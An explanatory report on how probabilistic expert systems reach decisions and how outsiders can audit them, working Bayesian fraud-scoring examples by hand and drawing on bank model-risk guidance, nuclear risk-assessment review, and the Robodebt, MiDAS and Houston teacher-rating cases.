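# Auditing probabilistic and mathematical decision procedures in expert systems

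## What is a probabilistic expert system, and how does it reach a decision?

An expert system is a computer program that gives reasoned guidance on a narrow problem that people usually take to a specialist, such as which disease accounts for a patient's symptoms. The term has no agreed definition, as Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues noted in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (1993), a review of the use of probability theory in the field. A probabilistic expert system calculates with probabilities. It applies expert knowledge, or data on past cases, to the facts of a new case and produces a number, such as the probability of a disease or a credit score. A person or another program then uses the number to make a decision about a patient, a borrower, a suspect or someone claiming benefits.

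Auditing such a system means examining it independently of its developer, against a stated standard, and reaching a finding. An auditor needs to know where people entered numbers or made choices in the procedure, which is easiest to see in a case small enough to work by hand.

### Fixed rules, scorecards and probability models

Some expert systems contain no probabilities, only rules that their designers write in advance, in the form "if this condition holds, draw that conclusion". *Validation Guidelines for the Use of an Expert System with Forensic Samples* (2025), by SWGDAM, a group of scientists from US and Canadian forensic laboratories, covers programs of this type. The software reads a DNA profile that should come from one person and checks it against the laboratory's quality rules. A person normally has at most two variants at each tested site outside the sex chromosomes, so the software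 sends a profile with a third peak at such a site to a human analyst. A profile that meets every rule passes without manual review.

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had a simple diagnostic algorithm to help junior doctors who took telephone calls about newborn babies with suspected heart disease. Across 400 cases, it reached the right diagnosis 76% of the time, against 64% for the hospital's doctors and 45% for the paediatricians who referred the babies. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found its simplicity and transparency attractive. But it worked poorly when data were missing or when observers described the same signs differently, so the hospital wanted a probabilistic system.

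A scorecard gives points for each characteristic of a case and adds them up. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) includes a sample credit scorecard in which a monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 carries −3 points. An applicant who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment gets 8 points, one such late payment brings −13, and two or more bring −29. An applicant with a monthly income of 4,000 and one such late payment therefore gets −16 points on these two characteristics, but would get 5 with none. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), a typical model had eight to fifteen characteristics. Developers usually derived the points from past loans by logistic regression, a statistical method that fits the logarithm of the odds of default as a weighted sum of the characteristics.

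A finished scorecard looks like a set of fixed rules that anyone can apply with a pencil. It differs from such rules in where its numbers came from. Poretschkin and Naeven distinguish a mapping that people specify completely from one in which people choose the form and data determine the numbers. They add a further step, in which data also determine which characteristics enter the model. They conclude that one has to look at the whole workflow that produced a model, since the final formula does not show how much of it came from data.

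A probability model, such as a Bayesian network, represents the uncertain facts of a case as variables and assigns probabilities to each variable's possible values, given the values of the variables that directly influence it. The software can then calculate the probability of any hypothesis from whatever evidence is available, even when the record is incomplete.

### A benefit claim, worked by hand

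Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a warning sign, such as an address that does not match another register, appears in 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. These three percentages are the model. When a claim comes in with the warning sign, that sign is the evidence, and the system uses the model to calculate the probability that the claim is fraudulent.

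The probability before anyone looks at the evidence is the prior, here 1%. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(fraud | sign) = P(sign | fraud) × P(fraud) / P(sign)

The vertical bar means "given". The same rule holds for the opposite hypothesis, that the claim is honest. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(sign), which appears in both, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

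posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, which is a posterior probability of 18 / (18 + 99), or 15.4%.

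Counting claims gives the same result. Of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent, and 90 of these show the sign. The other 9,900 are honest, but 5% of them, or 495, also show it. Of the 585 claims with the sign, 90 are therefore fraudulent, or 15.4%. Although the sign is strong evidence of fraud, most claims that show it are honest because honest claims are so much more common. The 90% figure is the share of fraudulent claims that show the sign, which is a different quantity from the share of claims with the sign that are fraudulent.

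Suppose the claim shows a second sign, which also appears in 90% of fraudulent and 5% of honest claims. If the signs are independent among fraudulent claims and also among honest ones, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds become 18 × 18 = 324 to 99, and the probability rises to 76.6%. This result depends on the independence assumption, and real warning signs often overlap.

If the agency looks for a sign and doesn't find it, that is also evidence. The absence of the second sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. If the first sign is present and the second is absent, the probability of fraud falls from 15.4% to 1.9%. The 15.4% figure applies only while nobody has checked for the second sign, so a program that recorded "not checked" as "absent" would wrongly give 1.9%.

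Scorecards do much the same calculation with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Lenders divide each characteristic into bands and give each band a "weight of evidence". *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) defines this as the logarithm of a ratio, the share of good borrowers who fall in the band divided by the share of bad borrowers who do. This ratio is a likelihood ratio. The fraud example becomes a scorecard if we take natural logarithms, multiply them by ten and round. Every claim starts at −46 points, for the prior odds of 1 to 99, and each sign adds 29. A claim with one sign scores −17, and a claim with two scores 12. A score of zero corresponds to a 50% probability of fraud.

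*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes how the developer of a conventional logistic scorecard also multiplies each weight of evidence by a fitted coefficient, which takes account of the other characteristics on the card. If two characteristics largely repeat each other, the coefficients can shrink their combined effect. The hand calculation in effect sets every coefficient to one, which is correct only if the signs are independent in the sense above.

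### The claim as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their direct dependencies, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The fraud example needs three variables:

```
             Fraud?
            /      \
           v        v
       Sign 1?    Sign 2?
```

| Fraud? | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.01 |
| No | 0.99 |

Both signs have the same table:

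| Fraud? | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table. For a fraudulent claim with both signs it is 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0081, and for an honest claim with both signs it is 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002475. Dividing the first number by their sum gives 76.6% again. The missing arrow between the two signs represents the independence assumption. Networks of this shape, with one cause and several separate signs, are called "naive Bayes". Statisticians have also called them "idiot's Bayes", because the assumption is so often wrong.

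Larger networks drop the assumption where experts know it is false. Spiegelhalter and colleagues worked with Great Ormond Street Hospital on CHILD, a network of 20 variables for newborns who look blue from lack of oxygen. These variables can combine in more than a billion ways, too many for anyone to state a probability for each. Because each variable depends directly on only a few others, 230 numbers were enough, and a specialist supplied them from judgement.

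One chain in CHILD shows the effect of the additional structure. The disease PAIVS, a blockage between the heart and the lungs, usually thickens the muscle of the left ventricle, and the referring doctor may report the thickening by telephone. The specialist put the chance of thickening at 90% with PAIVS and 10% with most of the alternatives. The specialist's figures for the report match those in the fraud example, at 90% when the thickening is present and 5% when it is not. A report is therefore strong evidence of thickening, with a likelihood ratio of 18. It is weaker evidence of PAIVS, because the thickening can occur without the disease and the disease without the thickening. Combining both tables gives a probability of a report of 0.815 with PAIVS and 0.135 with most other diseases, a ratio of about six. In the network, the report raised the probability of PAIVS from 22% to 64%, and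 two further findings, from an X-ray and an oxygen reading, raised it to 76%. CHILD was a demonstration, because the hospital did not yet have the computing facilities to put such a system into service.

### From the probability to the decision

None of these calculations tells the agency what to do about a claim at 15.4% or at 76.6%. For that it needs a decision threshold, the probability at which the recommendation changes, and a threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of fraud. If the agency acts against the claimant, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper course when

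p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

and rearranging the terms gives the rule: act when

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a missed fraud and a false accusation are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The agency then acts on the claim with two signs but not on the claim with one. It would act on a single sign only if it considered a missed fraud more than five and a half times as bad as a false accusation. Asking an honest claimant for another document does far less harm than stopping their payments, so a probability that justifies the request may not justify stopping the payments.

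Medicine has used such thresholds for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and order the test if it is in between. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2025) gives the example of a suspected brain tumour, where a physician might order a CT scan if the probability of a tumour is between 4.5% and 56%. Without a scan, the physician would operate above 15%. By the formula above, this means the physician counts an untreated tumour as nearly six times as bad as a needless operation.

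van der Gaag and Renooij place these thresholds outside the Bayesian network, in a separate layer of the software, because they express preferences about outcomes and the network holds only probabilities. Credit works in a similar way. In figures from Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, about 40% of new accounts went seriously wrong among people with scores below 520, against fewer than 1% among people with scores of 760 or more. The score ranks the risk, but each lender sets its own cut-off to suit its business strategy, as the Federal Reserve Board explained, and two lenders can treat the same applicant differently without either having miscalculated. An auditor who checked only the model would miss this part of the decision.

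### From early diagnosis programs to today's tools

Medical researchers were using Bayes' rule in diagnosis programs before the term "expert system" was common. Warner and colleagues applied the naive model to congenital heart disease in 1961. In 1972, de Dombal and colleagues described a program for acute abdominal pain, which later ran in several hospitals and on submarines. These programs worked only when there were few possible diseases and the signs were roughly independent. In larger fields neither condition held, and in the 1970s researchers turned to rule-based expert systems such as MYCIN, which advised on bacterial infections and attached rough numerical weights to its rules.

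In the mid-1980s, Bayesian networks brought back proper probabilities, and the networks quickly grew larger. PATHFINDER, a system for lymph node diseases, required over 75,000 subjective probabilities and became a commercial product, INTELLIPATH. Credit scoring developed separately, starting in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American stores and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest US banks had adopted it.

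Today a program's name is often a poor guide to whether it is a probabilistic expert system. In forensic science "expert system" is still an official term. NIST's entry *expert system* in a glossary of forensic terms and the SWGDAM guidelines both use it for software that applies a laboratory's quality rules to DNA data. The SWGDAM guidelines exclude samples that mix the DNA of several people. For those, laboratories can use probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates a likelihood ratio for whether a given person contributed to the mixture. This software is much closer to the fraud example than the rule-based programs are, but it goes by other names. British government guidance, for instance, is titled *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*.

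Lenders speak of scorecards and credit-scoring models. In medicine, van der Gaag and Renooij treat "expert system" as the early name for what they call knowledge-based or decision-support systems, and they list diagnosis and prognosis among the published applications of Bayesian networks. The European Commission still uses the older term. Its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) classify expert systems as artificial intelligence and give early programs for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. It is less clear whether a scorecard built by logistic regression also counts as artificial intelligence. One passage in the guidelines seems to exclude it, but Poretschkin and Naeven find the wording confusing enough to support either reading.

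## What would an outside reviewer need in order to audit one?

Suppose the agency in the fraud example stops a claimant's payments because its software calculated a 76.6% probability of fraud. The claimant disputes the decision and asks for an outside review. How much the reviewer can find out depends largely on what the agency and its supplier recorded before the dispute began, and on how much of it they will hand over.

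### Auditability, transparency, explainability and reproducibility

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. An auditor needs documentation, traceable data and access to logs, so auditability depends on the organisation's procedures as well as its software.

Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, by which they mean the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. The agency could publish its three percentages and still be impossible to audit if it kept no record of what its staff entered for each claim. Explainability means making the workings understandable to people. A letter telling the claimant that her address did not match another register partly explains the decision, but it doesn't show whether the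 sign really appears in only 5% of honest claims. An auditor can also test a system that nobody finds easy to understand, for instance by comparing its predictions with what happened. Verma and colleagues therefore treat transparency and explainability as aids to auditability, which can exist to some degree without them.

Reproducibility is narrower. It means that the same inputs, run through the same version of the system, give the same output. This is worth having, but it doesn't show that the output is correct, because a faulty program also repeats its mistakes.

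### Six questions about one fraud score

An audit of the disputed decision has to answer six questions:

1. Which inputs and which version of the system produced the result?
2. Can someone else reproduce it?
3. Does the software implement the model that the developer describes?
4. Are the model's assumptions justified?
5. Do its results match what later turns out to be true?
6. Is the reviewer independent, and able to force a correction?

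To document the inputs and version, the agency's file should show that staff recorded both warning signs as present, when and from which registers they did so, and which percentages and threshold applied that day. These details can change the result. Suppose the agency has since learned that the signs are more common among honest claimants than it thought, and has raised the 5% figures to 10%. The current version gives the same claim a 45% probability of fraud, below the 50% threshold. A reviewer with only the current version would think the software had malfunctioned, when it had followed the older tables.

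With the right inputs and version, a reviewer can reproduce the result in a minute with a calculator. The reviewer also needs to know how closely the two results must match. If the agency uses the scorecard form of the model, which rounds the points, a claim with both signs scores 12, and converting that score back gives 76.9%. The difference from 76.6% comes from rounding and is harmless, but the auditor can call it harmless only if there is a stated tolerance to compare it with.

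Checking that the software implements the stated model is verification. Each sign can be present, absent or not checked, so there are nine possible claims, and the model fixes the right answer for all of them:

| | Sign 2 present | Sign 2 absent | Sign 2 not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 present | 76.6% | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| Sign 1 absent | 1.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Sign 1 not checked | 15.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

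A program that treats "not checked" as "absent" gets the five combinations with an unchecked sign wrong and the other four right. An auditor who tested it only on complete records would pass it. With two signs, an auditor can easily test every combination, but a network the size of CHILD has far too many, so auditors must test a sample and may miss the combinations that fail.

Ordinary software checks also do not cover the numbers in the tables, where a wrong entry can do as much damage as a wrong line of code. In his doctoral thesis, *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, Douthwaite (2018) argued that existing software safety standards would miss many features of such systems that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. He drew up separate verification and validation objectives for the data, the model and the computation, and used a form of sensitivity analysis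 to find the variables that most need scrutiny.

The fraud model's assumptions include the three percentages, the threshold and the independence of the two signs. If both registers are slow to record a change of address, half of the honest claimants who show the first sign might also show the second. Both signs would then appear in 2.5% of honest claims, but the model multiplies 5% by 5% and gets 0.25%. With the correct figure, the probability of fraud for a claim with both signs would be 24.7%, less than a third of what the software reported. The agency would have stopped payments to someone who is probably honest, even though the software followed its specification exactly.

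Records of past claims could expose this error. If the model were right, about 106 of every 10,000 claims would show both signs, and about 81 of those would be fraudulent. With the overlap between registers, about 329 claims would show both. The auditor could see that the count was about three times what the model predicted before anyone had investigated a claim. To check the probabilities, the auditor would need to know which claims were fraudulent, and an agency that investigates only high-scoring claims will not know this about the others.

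None of this helps the claimant if the reviewer works for the manager who bought the software, or if the agency can file the report without acting on it. Here a correction would mean changing the model and then reopening the decisions that relied on it. The agency may be reluctant to do that, so someone must have the authority to order it.

### How much the reviewer may see

Reviewers rarely get everything. At one extreme, they can only enter invented claims and read off the answers. In a model this small that is surprisingly informative, provided the software displays enough decimal places. A claim with neither sign checked returns the prior, 1%. Adding the first sign as present shows that its likelihood ratio is 18, and entering it as absent gives the other ratio, 0.105. If a is the share of fraudulent claims with the sign and b the share of honest ones, then

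a / b = 18 and (1 − a) / (1 − b) = 0.105

and the only solution is a = 0.90 and b = 0.05. One more query, with both signs present, shows that the software multiplies the ratios and so assumes independence. The reviewer has now recovered most of the model without opening a document. But the queries give no hint of whether 1% is the true rate of fraud, or of whether last year's version used the same numbers. If the software displays only "investigate" or "pay", they give away much less.

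| Access | What the reviewer can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the current version repeats its results, and how it treats the cases tried | Past versions, the grounds for the numbers, real outcomes |
| Documents | What the stated model is and why the developer chose its assumptions; with queries, whether the software implements it | Whether the documents describe what actually ran |
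| Data | What staff entered for a past claim; whether the percentages and the independence assumption hold; whether results match outcomes | Software faults that the recorded cases do not bring out |
| Code | How the program handles inputs that testers did not think of; with the old version and inputs, exact reproduction | Whether the numbers suit the people the agency deals with |
| Development history | Which version ran on a given day, which alternatives the developer rejected, when anyone reported a fault | Real outcomes, unless the reviewer also has the data |

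These kinds of access work best together. The nine-case test, for example, needs both queries and a document that specifies the right answers. People have long disputed whether thorough testing can replace access to the code, especially for DNA software.

Verma and colleagues distinguish narrow audits, which probe outputs and need no cooperation from the developer, from broad audits, which examine how an organisation builds and governs its systems and require its cooperation. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The company that makes it keeps the formula and weights secret, so journalists at ProPublica could not trace how it produced a defendant's score, but in 2016 they compared its scores with what defendants later did. They found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants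 high-risk at about twice the rate of white defendants. The company disputed the charge of bias.

However much access a reviewer has, their independence depends on who appoints and pays them, and the effect of their findings depends on what the developer or user is required to do in response.

### How banks check their models

Banks have years of experience with such reviews because they depend on models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much risk they are carrying. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage the risks of using models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

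Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis that can lead to changes in the model. The agencies say the people doing this need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. This comes close to the last of the six questions, though the agencies are describing authority within the bank.

Under SR 26-2, reviewers judge a model's conceptual soundness by examining and documenting its design, including its main assumptions, the qualitative judgements behind it and the choice of data. For the fraud model, that would mean asking why anyone believed the two signs were independent. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with other models. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with real results. The agencies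 consider this especially useful where a design relies heavily on expert judgement, as CHILD's did. Monitoring continues after the model goes into use, because products, customers and markets change.

Many banks buy their models, and the Federal Reserve and its partners acknowledge that the vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology. They still expect the bank to understand the product's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. They don't explain how a bank should assess a methodology it cannot see. In practice, the bank has to rely more on outcomes analysis, and it can do much of this because it eventually learns which of its borrowers defaulted.

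The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover simple arithmetic, deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, or generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to include. A scorecard fitted by logistic regression would seem to be covered, since statistical theory produced its points, while a list of lending rules that a manager wrote from experience would not be, even though the two might turn down the same applicant.

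The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. The agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

### How nuclear regulators learned to review a risk calculation

Nuclear safety poses a harder problem, because the event that matters most hardly ever happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was a pioneering attempt to calculate the probability and consequences of reactor accidents. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt at the time, so the study team had to calculate the probability of one from the failure rates of components.

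It did so with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one event, such as a burst pipe, and follows its possible consequences. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes. When an accident requires several independent failures, analysts multiply their probabilities, so three failures with a 1 in 100 chance each give a one in a million chance of an accident. If a single fire can cause all three, the true probability may be far higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it undermines the calculation just as the overlapping registers undermine the fraud score.

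After a member of Congress expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument. After a year, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that they could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study team had understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, but most of them considered the underlying method sound. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that the risk was far below what experience alone could establish.

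Their discussion of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 shows what a review of assumptions can catch. The fire knocked out several safety systems that should have been independent of one another, and after five and a half hours the last four pressure relief valves failed. The study team wanted to know how likely those valves were to have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off coolant faster. It assumed that they failed at random, at a constant rate, with an average time to failure of 5.5 hours. This gives

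P(failure within 5.5 hours) = 1 − e^(−5.5/5.5) = 63%

The arithmetic is correct and anyone can reproduce it, but the valves had not failed at random. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which frequent use had emptied. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have roughly one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

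They also found the study "inscrutable". The document was nearly a foot thick, with no continuous page numbers or index, and a reader had to go from appendix to appendix to follow one calculation. They thought a serious reader should be able to reproduce the calculations without undue difficulty. A calculation that such a reader couldn't reproduce might still be right, they added, but nobody had a reason to trust it. The study's inscrutability had also crippled its peer review, which they considered the best way to make such complex work credible. The Executive Summary, the most widely read part, struck them as a reassuring statement for the public that played down the uncertainties and the consequences of an accident.

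Supporters of the study accepted part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* set the Lewis findings beside reviews for the electricity industry's research institute. The company argued that the estimates were most likely pessimistic by a factor of about 12, but it also calculated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The two sides disagreed about whether the central figure was pessimistic, and neither could settle the question from outcomes because there were no core melts to count.

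The NRC responded to the review within months with a policy statement, Hendrie (1979), which its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979. In it, the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff to enclose the Lewis report with every future copy of the study and to find out how far past and pending licensing decisions had relied on the study. It also supported wider use of the study's method where the data were good enough. When the NRC drafted a successor study in 1989, its commissioners asked for a peer review because the results would help shape safety policy.

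Peer review of probabilistic risk assessments is now routine. A nuclear plant that wants to use an assessment in a regulatory application can have reviewers examine it against a published technical standard. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, a guide for light-water reactors, the agency then does not need to review the basic assessment in depth, and its staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. The NRC has resisted reducing peer review to a checklist. A table of its positions published by Sandia National Laboratories records an objection to wording that implied peer review was "solely an audit".

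The arrangement has had weaknesses. Reviewers record their concerns as "Facts and Observations", but as late as 2014 a working group at the NRC (2014) noted that there was no explicit guidance on how to close them out. The companies under review also help to write the procedure. In *Availability of NEI 20-09*, Anderson (2020) submitted peer-review guidance for newer reactor types to the NRC on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, and asked the agency to endorse it. This falls short of self-regulation because the NRC can refuse.

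### Would this work for the benefit claimant?

The technical methods of both practices apply well to the fraud model. A reviewer could examine its conceptual soundness, compare its results with outcomes and insist, as Lewis and colleagues did, on being able to follow a calculation from start to finish. The agency has fewer reliable outcomes to compare against than a bank, because it learns little about claims it never investigates, but it has far more than the nuclear industry had in 1975.

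Independence is a bigger difficulty. SR 26-2 allows a bank's own employees to validate its models, and the agencies judge the process more by the rigour of the review than by where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This is reasonable because employees can see an in-house model's code, data and development history, and can stop a bad model before it reaches a customer, while outsiders may only be able to query it. But an employee who checks the bank's own model is not independent of its developer in the sense that an audit requires. Verma and colleagues also report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. This matters less for a bank, whose findings are meant for its own managers and supervisors, than for a claimant, who needs a finding that she and an appeal body can rely on.

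Banks and the benefits agency also have different reasons to correct a mistake. The Federal Reserve and its partners define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples, such as financial loss and errors in financial statements, are harms to the bank. A bank that lends to too many bad borrowers loses money and will want to know why. When the benefits agency wrongly accuses someone, most of the harm falls on the claimant, and the agency may never notice.

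People in the claimant's position have no part in either process. SR 26-2 gives a rejected borrower no role in validation, and nuclear peer review involves only plant operators, technical reviewers and the regulator. The Lewis group did hear from concerned citizens, and its experience suggests why specialists hesitate to include more outsiders. Its members complained that a "peer comment" on reactor safety had come to mean anything that anybody wrote, so that responsible criticism was lost among other material. Yet a claimant knows things that no specialist does, such as that she moved house in March. A reviewer who heard similar reports from enough claimants would soon suspect that the two registers contained the same error.

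She also wants a review of her own case, which neither process offers. Bank validators and nuclear peer reviewers examine a model. If they found that the two warning signs overlapped, they would ask for a better model, which would put future claims with both signs at 24.7%. The NRC went further in 1979, when it had its staff trace which earlier decisions had relied on the discredited figures. Under SR 26-2, a bank that discovers such a fault would consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding its model, but the guidance has no provision for applicants the bank has already turned down. Unless a statute or a court requires otherwise, the agency could also repair its software and leave her payments stopped.

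## Why has the inability to check these systems become a public concern?

Between 2011 and 2019, public bodies in Australia, Michigan and Houston used automated calculations to demand money from benefit recipients, penalise unemployed people for fraud and push teachers out of their jobs. Few of those affected could find an error in their own case, and those who did could rarely get the underlying rule changed. Only Houston used a statistical model, while the mistake in Australia, and much of the one in Michigan, was simple arithmetic.

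### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The amount of benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the department used annual income totals from the tax office. Its software spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference.

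Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lawfully claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her annual income of A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. Under a hypothetical rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × A$800 = A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in all, even though she owes nothing.

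Her annual total is correct, so a check against the tax records would find no fault. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but this doesn't cancel the error because she received no benefit then. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, so a tester who tried only steady earners would have passed it. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially unlikely to fit the assumption of steady income, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

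An average can be a good reason to ask someone about their income, but the department treated an unsatisfactory answer, or none, as proof of the debt. Some demands concerned income from as far back as 2010–11, so people might need payslips that were years old. The department then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Several people did check the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. Once the scheme was running, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but the department continued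 to use it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017 after public criticism and concluded that it complied with the law. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, partly explains this failure. The Commission found on the balance of probabilities that one senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, misled colleagues while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It cleared four other people and considered the admissible evidence too weak for criminal charges. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

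Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement, and the new one adds as much as A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. By 2023 the scheme had instead cost a net A$565 million or so, according to public inquiry figures that a minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reported that the inquiry also identified at least three suicides that appeared to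 result from debt notices.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake, but the accusation was more serious. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties, often without any employee reviewing the result. Government Technology reported that the agency also ran MiDAS on old claims, some from 2007.

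Employers reported quarterly wage totals to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which averaged them over the whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been working while claiming. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's progress report on cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to this averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

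The state auditor found in 2016 that only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time.

After federal officials raised concerns, the agency began to review its own findings. Its first review covered 22,427 of 53,633 computer-flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) recorded. The final count, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed:

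| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages amount to about 44,000 reversed findings of fraud, which requires intent. The agency said that in most of these cases the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. A mismatch between two wage figures can suggest an overpayment, but it cannot show intent.

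The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. It also reached an agreement in a federal lawsuit in 2017, but a separate damages case that began in 2015 continued in the state courts. Bridge Michigan reported a state payout in autumn 2022 and a later $78 million contract with Deloitte to replace MiDAS.

### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a value-added model supplied by the software company SAS. Value-added models use statistics to estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. SAS then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how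 much such an estimate can vary by chance, to get an index. An index of 2 or more meant "well above" average and an index below −2 meant "well below", with three ratings in between.

If a teacher's pupils gain three points less than the state average and the standard error is 1.2 points, her index is −2.5 and her rating is "well below". With a standard error of 2 points, the same shortfall gives −1.5, which is only "below". To check her rating, she needs to know how SAS calculated both the shortfall and the standard error. Even if the standard errors are right and the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 exactly average teachers will have an index below −2 by chance in any one year.

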